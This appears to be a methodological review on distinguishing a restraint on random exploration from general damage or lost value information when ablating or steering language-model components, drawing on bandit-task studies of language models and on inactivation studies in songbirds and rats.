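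In Bullinaria's network, the items furthest from the threshold for a correct response at the end of training tended to be the last to fail as damage increased. Because of this ceiling effect, off-task questions that a model answers very securely can miss damage large enough to change its choices between machines.

All five models in Li and Subramani's study scored 100% on the name task before ablation, and ablating the task's own neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged. The models' preference for the right name may still have weakened. To find out, a researcher would have to look at the logit gap or the probability of the right name.

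A task can also be too hard to reveal damage. Gemma 2 2B scored 51% on the true-or-false expressions, where guessing would score 50%, so an unchanged score after ablation is not evidence that the network is intact.

The best off-task questions have logit gaps similar to those in the casino prompts. The researcher should report how the gaps change and how often the right answer has the highest logit. If the gaps shrink by the same proportion in the casino prompts and in arithmetic, the ablated component probably affects certainty in general rather than exploration in particular.

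A small test can miss damage. If accuracy falls from 90% to 86% on 200 questions, the difference is eight answers and may not be statistically significant. Researchers should decide in advance how large a loss would matter and use enough questions to rule it out.

### Which checks to use

Each check below covers something the others can miss. The table shows what we would expect if only one explanation were true.

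| Check | Broad damage | Specific value impairment | More exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary text | Worse | Little change | Little change |
| Unrelated questions in the casino format | Worse | Little change | Little change |
| Reading back a payout | Worse | Little change | Little change |
| Naming the machine with the higher average | Worse | Worse or less certain | Little change |
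| Choosing when no future choices remain | Noisier | Noisier | Little change |

**Ordinary text.** Perplexity covers many abilities, but it averages over tokens and can miss a deficit confined to a few of them. Suppose the intact model has an average loss of 2.5 nats, and an ablation adds 3 nats on the 0.2% of tokens that require it to compare numbers. The probability of the right token there falls to a twentieth of its former value, but the average loss rises by only 0.006 nats and perplexity rises from 12.18 to 12.26, an increase of 0.6%. Reporting the loss on numbers and comparisons separately would reveal the deficit.

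A component might help the network recognise that it should answer with "F" or "J", and a test on ordinary text could easily miss this. To check for it, the researcher can describe machine F as red and machine J as blue, then ask which one is red. In Li and Subramani's study, the RelP circuits for the three multiple-choice tasks overlapped strongly (0.46 to 0.86), perhaps partly because the tasks share a format. A question about colours in the casino format is therefore a closer comparison than an arithmetic problem with a numerical answer.

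If the researcher replaces a head's activity with its mean over casino prompts, that value may carry false information when the network reads an encyclopedia article. The network could then fail the check because of the replacement value rather than the loss of the head. Computing a separate mean over each task's prompts, as Li and Subramani did, avoids this.

A researcher can test whether the ablated network can still retrieve the reward history from its prompt. In the original casino prompt, machine F paid 37 dollars and then 28. If the network outputs 15 when asked for F's second payout, it may have lost access to the payouts or mixed up the machines, and either error could explain its noisier choices. Asking about each payout in turn shows whether the problem affects one machine or one position in the text more than others.

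No set of unrelated tasks can cover everything a network does. Naufil found heads that affected neither English nor Hindi and suggested that some might matter for a language the study didn't test, such as Japanese. Passing a wide range of checks rules out broad damage for practical purposes, but the network may still have a narrow deficit.

### Checking value within the gambling task

The most important narrow deficit here is specific value impairment. After ablation, a network might predict text, add numbers and read back every payout as well as before, yet fail to combine the payouts into a value for each machine. More unrelated tasks wouldn't reveal this. The researcher has to test how well the network estimates each machine's value from the same payout histories it uses to choose.

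The simplest test is to ask the network which machine has the higher average so far. The researcher should ask this in a separate run, because asking before the choice could prompt a comparison the network would otherwise have skipped. The network should also answer immediately in both runs. If it can write out its calculations only when naming the better machine, it may pass the test by a method it can't use during the game.

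Both tests should use the same differences in value. The intact averages of 32.5 dollars for F and 13 dollars for J make the question easy, so an ablated network might still answer it correctly but fail when the averages are 32.5 and 30 dollars.

A model can still name the better machine correctly when its value signal is weaker, because halving every estimated difference in value leaves the same machine ahead. The researcher should therefore also check whether the logit gap for naming the better machine has shrunk. If it has, a weaker value signal could explain the noisier choices.

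The network could also use one route to report a value and another to act on it. The case of KF is a reason not to assume that one ability must depend on another. After ablation, the network might still name F with full confidence because the reporting route is intact, even though the value no longer reaches the process that chooses a machine. This would still be a specific value impairment, since the network couldn't use the values in its choices.

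The short games of the Horizon Task test whether the network can use what it knows to choose when no future choices remain and exploring has no benefit. If the ablation makes these choices noisier too, the extra variability looks like error, even if the network can name the better machine. If only choices that have others after them become noisier, a loss of value information that affects all choices equally is a less likely explanation.

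This check can't distinguish losing value information from removing a general restraint on variability. A component might keep choices consistent in every round, whether or not exploration would help. Ablating it would make the final choice noisier, just as losing value information would.

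## How well do studies of exploration in language models rule out damage?

Four studies have changed the internal activity of language models and measured exploration or something close to it. Three used a control intervention. None of the four tested the altered model on unrelated tasks or fully separated exploration from a loss of value information.

Two of the studies used ablation. The other two used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the residual stream instead of removing activity from it. Steering can also cause damage, because it can put later layers in states outside their normal distribution.

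### Steering models between categories of animals

In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to name as many different animals as they could. Models, like people, tend to list several related animals before moving to another group. Leckie and colleagues counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it, and treated switching as exploration and staying in a category as exploitation.

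They looked for a direction that predicts switches:

1. Record the residual stream at the token just before each animal.
2. Reduce each vector to 30 principal components, the directions along which these vectors vary most.
3. Train a logistic regression to predict from those 30 numbers whether the next animal will be a switch.
4. Convert the fitted weights back into one direction in the residual stream.

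In Gemma-2-9B, this method predicted switches with a score of up to 0.72 on categories left out of training (0.5 is chance). The researchers then added the direction to the residual stream, or subtracted it, while the model wrote its list. The added vector was half as long as the average residual stream vector, or a tenth as long in Qwen2.5-7B. The control was a random vector of the same length, perpendicular to the first.

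At 54 of the 73 layers tested, adding the switching direction raised the switching rate significantly more than adding the random direction did. These were 19 of 20 layers in Gemma-2-9B, 10 of 12 in Gemma-2-2B, 10 of 13 in Qwen2.5-7B, 9 of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and 6 of 13 in Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives switching rates at selected layers, with separate random controls for adding and subtracting.

| Model and layer | No steering | Direction added | Random control | Direction subtracted | Random control |
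|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 29% | 75% | 34% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 26 | 29% | 70% | 29% | 7% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 14 | 35% | 83% | 23% | 0% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 6 | 32% | 66% | 37% | 43% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 10 | 32% | 76% | 61% | 51% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 20 | 32% | 42% | 56% | 44% | 50% |

The best evidence against general damage comes from layer 26 of Gemma-2-9B. Adding the direction there more than doubled the switching rate, subtracting it nearly eliminated switching, and the random directions had almost no effect. If adding the direction only damaged the model and made its lists more haphazard, subtracting it would be unlikely to have the opposite effect.

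At layer 20 of the same model, both adding and subtracting the direction more than doubled the rate. An effect that doesn't depend on the sign looks much more like damage. Both changes also raised the rate more than the random directions did, so the random control probably did less damage than the steering. A random mixture of the 30 principal components would be a more demanding control, because it would lie in the same subspace as the steering direction.

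In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a random direction raised the switching rate above 32% at all 15 layers tested. At layer 10, it raised the rate by 29 percentage points, about two-thirds of the 44-point rise from adding the switching direction. Without this control, a researcher would have attributed the whole 44-point rise to the switching direction.

Comparing only with the random control can also mislead. At layer 6, subtracting the direction gave a switch rate of 43%, significantly below the random control's 67% but above the unsteered model's 32%. The comparison with the random control suggests that the direction matters, but subtracting it didn't make the model switch less than usual.

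The random controls also varied a lot. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, so the two random controls at a layer should have similar effects on average. But at layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, they gave rates of 23% and 64%. Leckie and colleagues tested significance by pooling individual switches, which doesn't account for differences between random directions. The steered rates of 83% and 0% lie outside both control rates, but two controls are too few to estimate how often other random directions would have effects that large.

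Switching rates alone don't show whether the lists were still good. In the example list from layer 26 of Gemma-2-9B with the direction subtracted, the first 21 names include "cow" and "goat" four times each, although the prompt asked for different animals. Repeating farm animals keeps the switching rate low, so the fall to 7% may partly reflect a failure to keep track of names already used. The example list with the direction added still consists of real animals, and only "sloth" is repeated.

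### Is switching category exploration?

Switching category is exploration in the sense used in foraging research, where an animal leaves one patch of food to look for another, but it isn't necessarily random exploration. The model receives no reward or other feedback after naming an animal, so it can't learn from naming an octopus whether sea animals are a better choice than farm animals.

A high switching rate doesn't require variable choices. A model that alternates between farm and sea animals in a fixed order switches category every time, but its output entropy is zero. Conversely, a model that picks at random among farm animals never switches, however high its entropy.

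Unsteered switching seems to depend on how many options are left. Leckie and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words the activity in a middle layer makes the model likely to produce. They counted how many of the 25 most active words were animals from the current category that the model hadn't yet named. As this number fell, switching became more likely. This fits a model that leaves a category when it runs out of animals. Leaving is the better choice at that point, so this result isn't evidence of random exploration.

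Damage could raise the switching rate in two ways. The model could lose track of the current category, which would make it less likely to stay in that category. It could also name animals at random, which would produce switches 90% of the time if there were ten equally common categories that didn't overlap. Either effect would resemble specific value impairment.

A flatter output distribution might also be enough to increase switching between categories. Leckie and colleagues found that animals that began a new category had lower probabilities than those that continued one, so raising the temperature should produce more switches. They generated every list at a temperature of 0.9. Repeating the unsteered task at higher temperatures would show how much flattening alone can increase switching.

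The results at layer 26 of Gemma-2-9B therefore make general damage an unlikely explanation for the increase in switching. Steering may instead have weakened the information that keeps the model in a category, or changed the model's tendency to switch. Counting the different animals in each steered list would help show whether the extra switching was useful.

### Steering agents in a bandit task

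Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, studied something closer to random exploration. Mixtral-8x7B repeatedly chose between two buttons, writing a short "thought" before each choice and seeing how many points it had won afterward. The points from each button had a standard deviation of 10. Even when both buttons gave 100 points on average, the model usually settled on one after a few rounds.

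To find a direction linked to variable choices, the researchers generated 25 responses in each round and calculated the entropy of the choices. They then combined the model's internal states into a vector:

u = (1/Z) Σₖ Σₜ hₜᵏ (zₜᵏ − z̄ᵏ)

Here zₜᵏ is the model's state just before it responds in round t of game k, z̄ᵏ is its average state in that game, hₜᵏ is the entropy of its choices in that round, and Z is the sum of the entropies. If a game had two rounds, with entropies of 0.6 and 0.1, the vector would be the first state minus the second, all multiplied by 0.36. It points from states with low entropy towards states with high entropy.

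Adding this vector in the middle layers substantially raised the entropy of the model's choices. The model also took longer to settle on one button, and its thoughts more often contained words such as "uncertainty" and "volatility". The vector had a similar effect when the prompt described slot machines instead of buttons, and the method worked in a second model, DBRX.

Two controls count against general damage. The researchers shuffled the numbers in the vector, which keeps its length but changes its direction, and the shuffled vector had no effect on the entropy of choices. They also tracked how many responses contained a valid choice, and found that entropy rose over a wide range of steering strengths before many responses became invalid.

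Raising the sampling temperature barely changed the entropy of choices, even at temperatures where the model could no longer produce valid responses. Making individual tokens more random therefore doesn't explain the steering effect. The model writes its thought before choosing a button, and many wordings can lead to the same choice.

These controls can't rule out a loss of value information. The entropy of choices fell quickly during a game, so the rounds with high entropy were mostly early ones. The vector may therefore also represent having seen few payouts. Adding it could make the model act as though it had seen fewer payouts, which might lead it to explore or to ignore evidence. Transfer from buttons to slot machines doesn't rule this out, because the model learns from payouts in the same way in both.

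A published transcript of a game played by the steered model suggests that it mishandled some evidence. Its first press of Button 1 won 127.07 points, but several rounds later it wrote that Button 1 had not come close to Button 2's best score, which was 119.97. One transcript can't show whether steering caused the error or how often such errors occurred, and Rahn and colleagues do not report testing the steered model's recall of payouts.

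They also do not report whether steering helped the model earn more points. Their results are evidence that a particular direction can make choices more variable, but not that the extra variability helped the model learn.

### Ablating features in an element-combining game

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) compared language models with people on the video game *Little Alchemy 2*. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines two elements at a time to discover new ones. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. In 500 trials, Llama 3.1 70B discovered an average of 25 elements and people discovered an average of 42.

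Pan and colleagues estimated how much two quantities affected a player's choices. The first, uncertainty, is higher for elements that the player has used less often:

Uₑ = √(log T / (tₑ + 1))

T is the number of trials so far, and tₑ is the number of times the player has chosen element e. Favouring elements with high uncertainty is a form of directed exploration. The second quantity, empowerment, measures how many further discoveries an element is likely to lead to. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Empowerment is closer to value because it estimates the future benefit of a choice.

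The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's internal states and found the features that correlated most strongly with uncertainty and with empowerment. In Llama 3.1 70B, the best uncertainty feature was in layer 2 (correlation 0.73) and the best empowerment feature was in layer 72 (correlation 0.55). They then set each feature to zero while the model played.

After the uncertainty feature was ablated, most trials were invalid because the model named elements it didn't have. Too few valid trials remained to estimate its strategy. Even small changes to the feature severely harmed performance. Pan and colleagues suggest that the early layer is important for understanding the task and its history. These results are clear evidence of damage, and Pan and colleagues do not claim that the ablation revealed a restraint on exploration.

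When the experiment was repeated in Llama 3.1 8B, enough valid data remained. Ablating the model's uncertainty feature greatly reduced the weight of uncertainty in its choices, but performance also fell markedly. The feature may support directed exploration, or the ablation may have left the model unable to process its past trials and therefore unable to identify the elements it had used least.

Ablating the empowerment feature in the 70B model reduced the influence of empowerment on its choices, as expected if the feature represents empowerment. But that influence was already near zero before the ablation, and the same experiment in the 8B model had little effect. Pan and colleagues do not report ablating an unrelated feature in the same layers, so it is hard to tell how much of either effect was specific to the empowerment feature.

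In their temperature experiment, raising the sampling temperature significantly increased the estimated weight of uncertainty, although a higher temperature only makes token choices more random. A model that keeps repeating old combinations favours elements it has used often. More random choices weaken that habit, which can appear in the analysis as a stronger preference for little-used elements. An ablation that only flattened the output distribution might therefore seem to increase directed exploration.

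### Ablating features linked to reward learning

Demircan and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on a task with sequences of two choices. The model earned less reward after they ablated a feature that tracked the temporal difference error. They had chosen the model's actions at random in the first 7 of 30 episodes so that learning depended less on its own exploration. The experiment therefore mainly measured how well the model learned from rewards.

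Results from a second task make value impairment an even more likely explanation. Llama was given another learner's moves and rewards in a grid and predicted that learner's next move. Ablating four features that closely tracked the temporal difference error made its predictions significantly worse, while ablating the least related features in the same layers had very little effect. Exploring had no benefit in this task because Llama was predicting someone else's moves, so a loss of information about value better explains the extra errors.

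To ablate a feature, the researchers replaced the residual stream with the sparse autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of it, which can itself cause damage. The control ablations used the same kind of reconstruction, so reconstruction error alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, Demircan and colleagues do not report matching the control features to the target features on activity, so the control ablations may have disturbed the network less.

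### Controls compared

| Study | Intervention and outcome | Control intervention | Check for damage within the task | Tested on unrelated tasks? | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leckie and colleagues | Steering; switching between categories | Random direction of equal length | None reported | No | Lost category information or a changed tendency to switch; general damage at some layers |
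| Rahn and colleagues | Steering; entropy of choices | Shuffled vector of equal length | Share of valid responses | No | Value impairment or more exploration |
| Pan and colleagues | Ablation; weights of uncertainty and empowerment | None reported | Invalid trials and elements discovered | No | General damage or a specific loss of information |
| Demircan and colleagues | Ablation; reward learning and prediction | Least related features in the same layers | None reported | No | Mainly value impairment |

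None of the control interventions was matched to the target by how much it reduced performance. Matching by length is a weaker control, as the results at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B suggest.

None of these four studies makes the exact mistake of ablating a component, seeing more random choices and concluding that the component had restrained random exploration. The risk of this mistake is therefore inferred from ablation research.

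*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested two ways of zeroing an attention head in GPT-2 Small on a copying task. The first zeroed part of the attention output after the layer had mixed its heads together, so it removed a little of every head's contribution. The second zeroed a single head before the mixing. The effects of the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057 across heads, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A researcher using the first method could mistakenly attribute a change in exploration to one head after disturbing every head in the layer.

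With the corrected method, five heads had larger effects than randomly chosen heads and other heads from the same layers, and the effects held up on new prompts. The evidence that these heads were specific to copying was not robust, though. The intact model scored 99.5% on the copying task but 0% on the arithmetic task used for comparison, so damage could not have lowered the arithmetic score.

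## What evidence would show that a component restrains random exploration?

Ruling out damage doesn't show that a component restrains exploration. Four further results would support that claim:

1. Strengthening the component makes choices less variable, and the network loses no skill.
2. Weakening the component in steps makes choices more variable in steps.
3. Putting the component's original activity back restores the original behaviour.
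4. The component's activity varies with how useful exploration is.

A component that only carries information about value can produce the first three results and sometimes the fourth, so the researcher also has to test what information about value the network contains. Biologists have found three of the four kinds of evidence in the brain circuits that control birdsong.

### A source of variability in songbirds

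A young zebra finch learns to sing by varying its song and gradually bringing it closer to an adult tutor's. One pathway in its brain produces the song through a cluster of neurons called RA. A second pathway sends signals to RA through another cluster, LMAN. Birds need the second pathway to learn a song but not to produce one they already know. Kao, Doupe and Brainard (2005) studied this pathway in adult birds in *Contributions of an avian basal ganglia-forebrain circuit to real-time modulation of song*. Stimulating LMAN immediately changed specific learned features of the song. Destroying LMAN prevented natural changes in the song's variability.

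Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005), in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, switched off LMAN in juvenile songbirds by injecting it on both sides of the brain with tetrodotoxin, which blocks nerve impulses. The birds typically began to sing again 0.5 to 1.5 hours later. In six birds aged 59 to 72 days, the researchers scored how much each syllable varied between renditions. The average score was 0.46 before the injection and fell by 0.20 after it. All 25 syllables became less variable, and the juveniles' song was then less variable than that of adults singing alone.

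Several controls support the result. Muscimol, a drug that silences neurons but not the nerve fibres passing by them, lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.27. Its effect wore off sooner than tetrodotoxin's, as expected from how long each drug is known to act. In the same birds, tetrodotoxin in a neighbouring nucleus about 1.25 mm away had no significant effect on the syllables.

Ölveczky and colleagues also injected RA with a drug that blocks most of the input from LMAN. Variability fell by 0.16 from 0.47, but the syllables kept their learned structure. Syllables sung after the injection scored 78.0 for similarity to those sung before it, about the same as the 77.7 that renditions from before the injection scored against each other. The drug also blocks some of RA's other inputs, so this experiment can't show that LMAN supplies the variability directly. Recordings make that more likely, because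 the firing patterns of LMAN neurons that project to RA had an average correlation of only 0.054 between renditions, compared with 0.90 for premotor neurons in adult birds.

Damage is an unlikely explanation for these results because variability fell and the learned song remained. The preserved song matters because a network that always outputs "J" is also less variable, but it has lost the skill. Many kinds of damage would blur a precise pattern, but few would remove its noise and leave the pattern intact. If variability had risen and skill had seemed intact, the researchers would have had to show that their tests had not missed a loss of skill.

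### Strengthening the component

LMAN increases variability, so a better candidate for a restraint is Area X, an earlier part of the same pathway. Heston, Simon and colleagues (2018), in *Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico‐basal ganglia circuit*, gave neurons in adult finches artificial receptors, so that a drug could excite the neurons in some birds and inhibit them in others. Exciting LMAN made syllables more variable and inhibiting it made them less so, without changing the syllables' average features, whereas inhibiting Area X raised variability between renditions and exciting it lowered variability.

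The excitation result matters most for a claim about restraint. If inhibiting Area X had only damaged the circuit, we would have little reason to expect exciting it to make the song more consistent. The changes in song also stayed within the range that birds show naturally when they practise or court a female.

The evidence for Area X is less clear than for LMAN. Manipulating Area X had smaller effects, and exciting it also changed the average structure of syllables. Inhibition increased the fluctuations in pitch within a syllable, but excitation did not reduce them. Heston and colleagues add that Area X contains many cell types with opposing connections, and they don't know how the drug affected each type.

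In a language model, a researcher can strengthen a head by multiplying its output by a number above 1. This test is good at ruling out general damage but poor at ruling out value impairment. For example, if a head that carries information about the payouts supplies half of a logit gap of 3, doubling its output widens the gap to 4.5 and lowers the entropy from 0.19 to 0.06 nats. The head passes the test even though it has no role in regulating exploration.

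Strengthening a component could make choices more consistent either by strengthening the value signal or by restraining random exploration. Asking the network which machine has the higher average can separate the two cases. A stronger value signal should also make the network more certain of its answer, while a stronger restraint on exploration should leave the answer unchanged. The games should leave the intact network fairly uncertain, so that its entropy has room to fall.

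### Weakening it in steps

A researcher can use the dose scale that Ahmad and colleagues propose to weaken a component within its natural range of activity. If variability rises steadily as the component weakens within that range, the effect doesn't depend on pushing later layers into an unusual state.

The steps are most useful when the researcher measures value knowledge at each one. In a hypothetical case, the entropy of choices rises from 0.20 to 0.30 nats when a head is reduced to 75% of its normal strength, while the logit gap for naming the better machine stays at 4. Lost value information is then unlikely to be the cause, at least if the network uses the same route to report values and to choose between machines. If the gap for naming the better machine instead shrinks in proportion to the gap for choosing it, a weaker value signal explains both changes.

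### Putting the activity back

In a language model, restoring an ablated component's activity may reveal nothing about whether the component restrains random exploration. If a researcher records the component's activity on a prompt, ablates the component and then puts the same activity back, the network repeats its original calculation. The output therefore returns to normal whatever the component does.

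In animals, recovery rules out some kinds of damage. The juvenile finches' song was variable again by the day after the injection, so the injection had not permanently injured the circuit. Permanent LMAN lesions alter the connections in RA within a few days, and in earlier studies the birds often took several days to sing again. Ölveczky and colleagues heard the song become less variable within hours, too soon for this rewiring to explain it. A language model's weights don't change after an ablation, so rewiring can't explain the effect there.

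Partially restoring a head's activity is more informative. A researcher can first replace the activity with its mean over a balanced set of short and long games, then with its mean over a balanced set of games of the same length as the current one. The second mean restores the head's information about the number of choices left, but not about the current payouts. If this brings the choices back to normal, the head can keep them consistent without payout information. If they stay noisy, the missing information more likely concerns value.

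### Does its activity follow the value of exploring?

A component that restrains exploration when exploration is useless should behave differently in short and long games. The researcher can give the network the same payouts with one or six choices left and compare the component's activity. A difference is weak evidence, because any component that encodes the number of choices left will show one. The evidence is stronger if the activity also changes when exploration becomes more valuable for another reason, such as when the network has been shown fewer payouts.

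A component that restrains exploration may be most active when exploration is greatest, so recordings of its activity can mislead. Area X neurons fire more when a male sings alone than when he courts a female, and his song is also more variable when he is alone. With only these recordings, a researcher might conclude that Area X generates the variability. Heston and colleagues suggest that LMAN produces the variability and also activates Area X, which then limits it.

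Internal signals may not distinguish random exploration from lost value information either. Luo and colleagues cite work on monkeys in which random exploration came with more variable activity and weaker choice-related signals in prefrontal circuits. A partial loss of value information could produce a similar pattern.

To test whether the component's activity causally affects exploration, a researcher can copy that activity from a short game into a long game with the same payouts. If the component restrains exploration in short games, choices in the long game should become more consistent. The reverse transfer should make short-game choices more variable. Because the payouts match, neither transfer introduces false evidence about which machine is better.

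Variability that serves exploration should also correlate with learning. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* (2019) examined monkeys' lapses, meaning failures to follow a known rule. In sessions with more lapses, the outcome of one trial influenced the next choice more (a correlation of 0.49 across 89 sessions). This counts against fatigue as the cause of the lapses, since fatigue should have reduced learning in those sessions. But a correlation across sessions can't show that the lapses themselves improved learning.

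### When inactivation makes behaviour noisier

Songbird research also includes the harder case, in which damage increases variability. In *Lesions in a songbird vocal circuit increase variability in song syntax* (2024), Koparkar, Warren and colleagues destroyed a nucleus called mMAN in seven adult Bengalese finches. The birds' syllables remained largely intact, but the order of the syllables became less predictable. Sequences that had been nearly fixed became less consistent, and the number of times birds repeated a syllable varied more.

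The intact syllables make general damage to singing unlikely. But Koparkar and colleagues leave open whether mMAN regulates variability for exploration or helps the two halves of the brain coordinate the order of syllables. In the second case, the extra variability would be a failure of sequencing. They did not test whether the birds could use the new variability to learn.

Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, had to distinguish exploration from lost value information more directly. Rats heard clicks, saw flashes or received both, and judged whether the rate was above or below 12.5 per second. In the standard version, they earned water by going right for a high rate and left for a low one. They sometimes chose the wrong side even with the clearest stimuli. The estimated rate of these lapses was 6% with both, 17% with flashes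 alone and 21% with clicks alone.

On one account, lapses are exploratory choices by animals still unsure what each action is worth. As evidence for this, cutting the water reward on the right from 24 to 16 microlitres increased lapses only when the right side was correct. Inattention should have affected both sides.

They then injected muscimol into one side of the secondary motor cortex or the posterior striatum. Lapses rose, but mainly when the correct action was towards the side opposite the injection. To see why this pattern is informative, suppose that the clearest stimuli give a logit gap of 3 in favour of the correct side, and that the injection affects rightward actions.

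| Change | Logit gap, right correct | Errors, right correct | Logit gap, left correct | Errors, left correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5% | 3 | 5% |
| Learned value of going right halved | 1.5 | 18% | 3 | 5% |
| Fixed effort cost added to going right | 1.5 | 18% | 4.5 | 1% |
| Temperature doubled | 1.5 | 18% | 1.5 | 18% |

Halving the value of going right has no effect when left is correct, because going right is then worth nothing. Weaker evidence for a high rate would mainly affect stimuli near the boundary rather than the clearest ones.

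Pisupati and colleagues compared a loss of evidence, a loss of value and added effort as explanations for the effects of inactivation. A loss of value fitted best overall, as well as in six of eight individual cases for the motor cortex and seven of eleven for the striatum. Added effort fitted the rest. A general rise in exploration would have increased lapses on both sides, so it doesn't match the pattern. In their model, inactivation produced more exploratory choices only because one action seemed less valuable, so it would have been a mistake to infer that these regions restrain exploration.

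The rats still chose almost perfectly when a light showed them which side would be rewarded, so a simple movement problem is unlikely. But these trials were so easy that a small deficit could have gone unnoticed. The injections also affected only one side of the brain, so a mechanism that restrained random exploration separately on each side might produce a similar asymmetry.

The same ambiguity arises in other inactivation studies. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (2019), muscimol made monkeys choose the less valuable target more often when the two values were close. Extra decision noise would have the same effect, but the researchers injected the drug where they had recorded neurons that track value, which favours a loss of value information as the explanation. *Modulation of value-based decision making behavior by subregions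 of the rat prefrontal cortex* (2020) used models of behaviour to separate learning from persistence and exploration, and found that inactivation reduced learning from both reward and punishment.

### Three invented components

Suppose a researcher ablates three components of a language model, A, B and C, one at a time. Each ablation raises the entropy of choices in long games from 0.20 to 0.48 nats (all figures in this example are invented). Ablating the control sets lowers the accuracy of choices in short games as much as ablating the target does, and the same value gaps appear in short and long games.

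| Test | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | C ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice entropy, long games (nats) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Matched control sets that raise it as much | – | 41 of 99 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Accuracy on unrelated questions | 92% | 71% | 92% | 91% |
| Accuracy in naming the machine that paid more | 97% | 80% | 54% | 97% |
| Choice entropy, short games (nats) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
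| Verdict | – | General damage | Specific value impairment | Possible restraint on exploration |

Ablating component A changes random exploration by a typical amount for the damage it does (p = 0.42), and it also makes the network worse at unrelated questions. A might still have some role in exploration, but these results are not evidence that it does.

B passes the first two checks, with a p-value of 0.01 against its controls. But ablating B also leaves the network barely better than chance at naming the machine that paid more, and makes its choices noisier in short games. A loss of information about value explains both results.

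Ablating C leaves value knowledge intact and makes choices noisier only when later choices could benefit. This pattern holds on every scale, and it is what we would expect if C limits how much the network explores when exploration is useful.

One of the two remaining explanations for C is that it helps the network work out the best choice, which may be harder when more rounds are left. To test this, the researcher can switch the machines' payouts partway through a game without telling the network. A network that explores more should discover the change sooner and earn more afterwards, while one that makes more planning mistakes has no such advantage.

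C may also carry the number of rounds left, so that ablating it makes the network behave as if a long game were even longer. The researcher can ask the network how many rounds remain, then test it in games where one machine is less familiar. If the ablation also strengthens the network's preference for the less familiar machine, C probably has a broader role in estimating how many rounds are left. If only the noise changes, a specific role in random exploration is more likely.

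Suppose the positive tests also succeed. Increasing C's output by half lowers the long-game entropy to 0.14 nats, halving C's output raises the entropy to 0.32 nats, and inserting C's activity from short games lowers it to 0.11 nats, all without changing value knowledge. The claim that C restrains random exploration is then well supported for this task and model, though C could still do other things, and a different gambling task might give another result.

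### The order of the tests

The cheapest tests need only a few hundred prompts and one ablation, so they should come before the search for matched controls. A sensible order is as follows:

1. **Test the intact network in short and long games.** Stop if its choices are equally variable in both.
2. **Repeat the ablation with a second baseline.** Calculate the entropy of each run over the two machines only. Stop if the rise disappears under every reasonable baseline except the first.
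3. **Ask about the payouts and the better machine.** Stop if the network has lost this information or become much less certain of it, because value impairment is then enough to explain the noise.
4. **Test unrelated tasks of similar difficulty.** Stop if performance falls enough to account for the noisier choices.
5. **Compare short and long games after the ablation.** If the noise rises equally in both, drop the claim that the component regulates exploration according to its usefulness. A constant restraint is still possible, but so is a weaker value signal.
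6. **Run the matched controls.** With 99 control sets and 400 prompts, this takes 39,600 runs, in addition to the search for suitable sets. Stop if many of the controls have the same effect.
7. **Strengthen, weaken and transfer the component's activity, then test later learning.** Drop the claim if strengthening the component makes choices noisier across its natural range, or if the extra variability never helps the network find a better option.

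A researcher who stops at the third step has still learned something about the component and can then study how it represents value.
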